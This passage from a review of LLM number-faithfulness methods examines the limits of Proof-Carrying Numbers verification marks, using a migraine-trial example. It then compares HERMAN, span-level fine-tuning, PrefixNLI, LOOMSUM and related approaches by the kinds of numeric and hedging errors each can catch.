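Only the display software can assign a verification mark, so the model can't create one by writing "verified" or a tick. The comparison is also very fast.

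The rule can require an exact match or allow rounding, a change of scale such as "thousand", or a small difference after a word like "about". In Solatorio's example, the database listed economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote that growth was "projected" to be 5.69%. Under the exact rule, the software flagged the harmless rounding. It did not flag the word "projected", although nothing in the retrieved record described the figure as a projection.

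Looser rules can accept wrong numbers. The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so a version that allows whole numbers would accept 6.4% for a true value of 5.7%, since both round to 6. The rule for changes of scale, as written, could also accept "$150" for $150 million, an error that Llama-3.3-70B often made with financial tables. Requiring the displayed number to equal the rounded source value would prevent the first error, and requiring the word "million" beside the number would prevent the second.

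A more basic limit is that the software compares the number with the tagged record, not with the sentence. Suppose the migraine trial's results are in a database. Record D gives the drug group's median as 6 migraine days over 12 weeks, and record P gives the placebo group's as 9:

| What the model writes | Tagged record | What the reader sees | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug group had a median of 6 migraine days | D | Verified | Yes |
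| The drug group had a median of 9 migraine days | D | Warning | No |
| The drug group had a median of 9 migraine days | P | Verified | No |
| The drug group had 6 migraines a month | D | Verified | No |
| The drug group had a median of 6 migraine days | None | No mark | Yes |

In the third row, 9 is the correct value for record P, but the sentence is about the drug group. The guarantee covers only the match between the 9 and record P. A reader who opens the details behind the mark might see the word "placebo" and notice the mistake, but readers who trust the mark might be less likely to look than if there were no mark. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole statement.

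The last row shows that an unmarked number isn't necessarily wrong. If the model often omits the tags, most numbers will be unmarked and the marks will be of little use. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models added tags reasonably often, but gives no rates, and the effect on errors hasn't been measured. The system also doesn't yet cover calculated values such as ratios, and it needs records that many documents don't have.

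*Nomad* (2026) describes a looser check that works on ordinary reports. Software searches for each number in the sources cited near it, then in the report's other sources, and gives a lower score if the number appears only in the other sources. This doesn't require tags or a database, but it only tests whether the number appears in a source, so it would accept the placebo group's 9 as the figure for the drug group.

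### Which errors each method addresses

The five main methods differ more in what they can catch than their headline results suggest, because three of them report only general faithfulness or ROUGE. The table combines what researchers measured with what each design makes possible:

| Method | Wrong values | Misattributed numbers | Quantifiers | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMAN | Yes, if another draft has the right value | Trained to detect them, with little evidence of success | No | No |
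| Span-level fine-tuning | Possible, not measured separately | Possible, if GPT-4o marks them | Possible, not measured | Possible for changed hedges, difficult for omitted ones |
| PrefixNLI | Possible, not measured separately | Possible, but similar wording can mislead it | Possible, not measured | Possible, not measured |
| LOOMSUM | Yes, with a small gain | Main target, with a small gain | Not a target | Keeps some qualifying text, not measured |
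| Proof-Carrying Numbers | Yes, for tagged numbers under a sound rule | No, unless the reader checks the record | No | No |

Wrong values are easiest to prevent where a database exists, because simple software can compare two numbers without understanding the sentence. Span-level training and PrefixNLI apply more widely, including to ordinary documents, but someone would need to test them on deliberately altered numbers before relying on them to prevent wrong values.

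The best direct evidence for hedges comes from the certainty prompts that Belem and colleagues tested. The wording of a prompt matters, because the general request for accuracy that Peters and Chin-Yee tried mostly backfired, and prompts for financial summaries can change only how many numbers a model includes. Span-level training could also target hedges and quantifiers if annotators marked every "most" that should be "some" and every "is" that should be "may be". DPO could use pairs that differ only in those words.

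Catching misattributed numbers may require combining methods. A tag from Proof-Carrying Numbers identifies the record behind a number, so an entailment checker would only have to compare the sentence with that short record instead of a long document. If the sentence is "The drug group had a median of 9 migraine days" and the record is labelled "placebo group", even a small checker should have a good chance of detecting the conflict.
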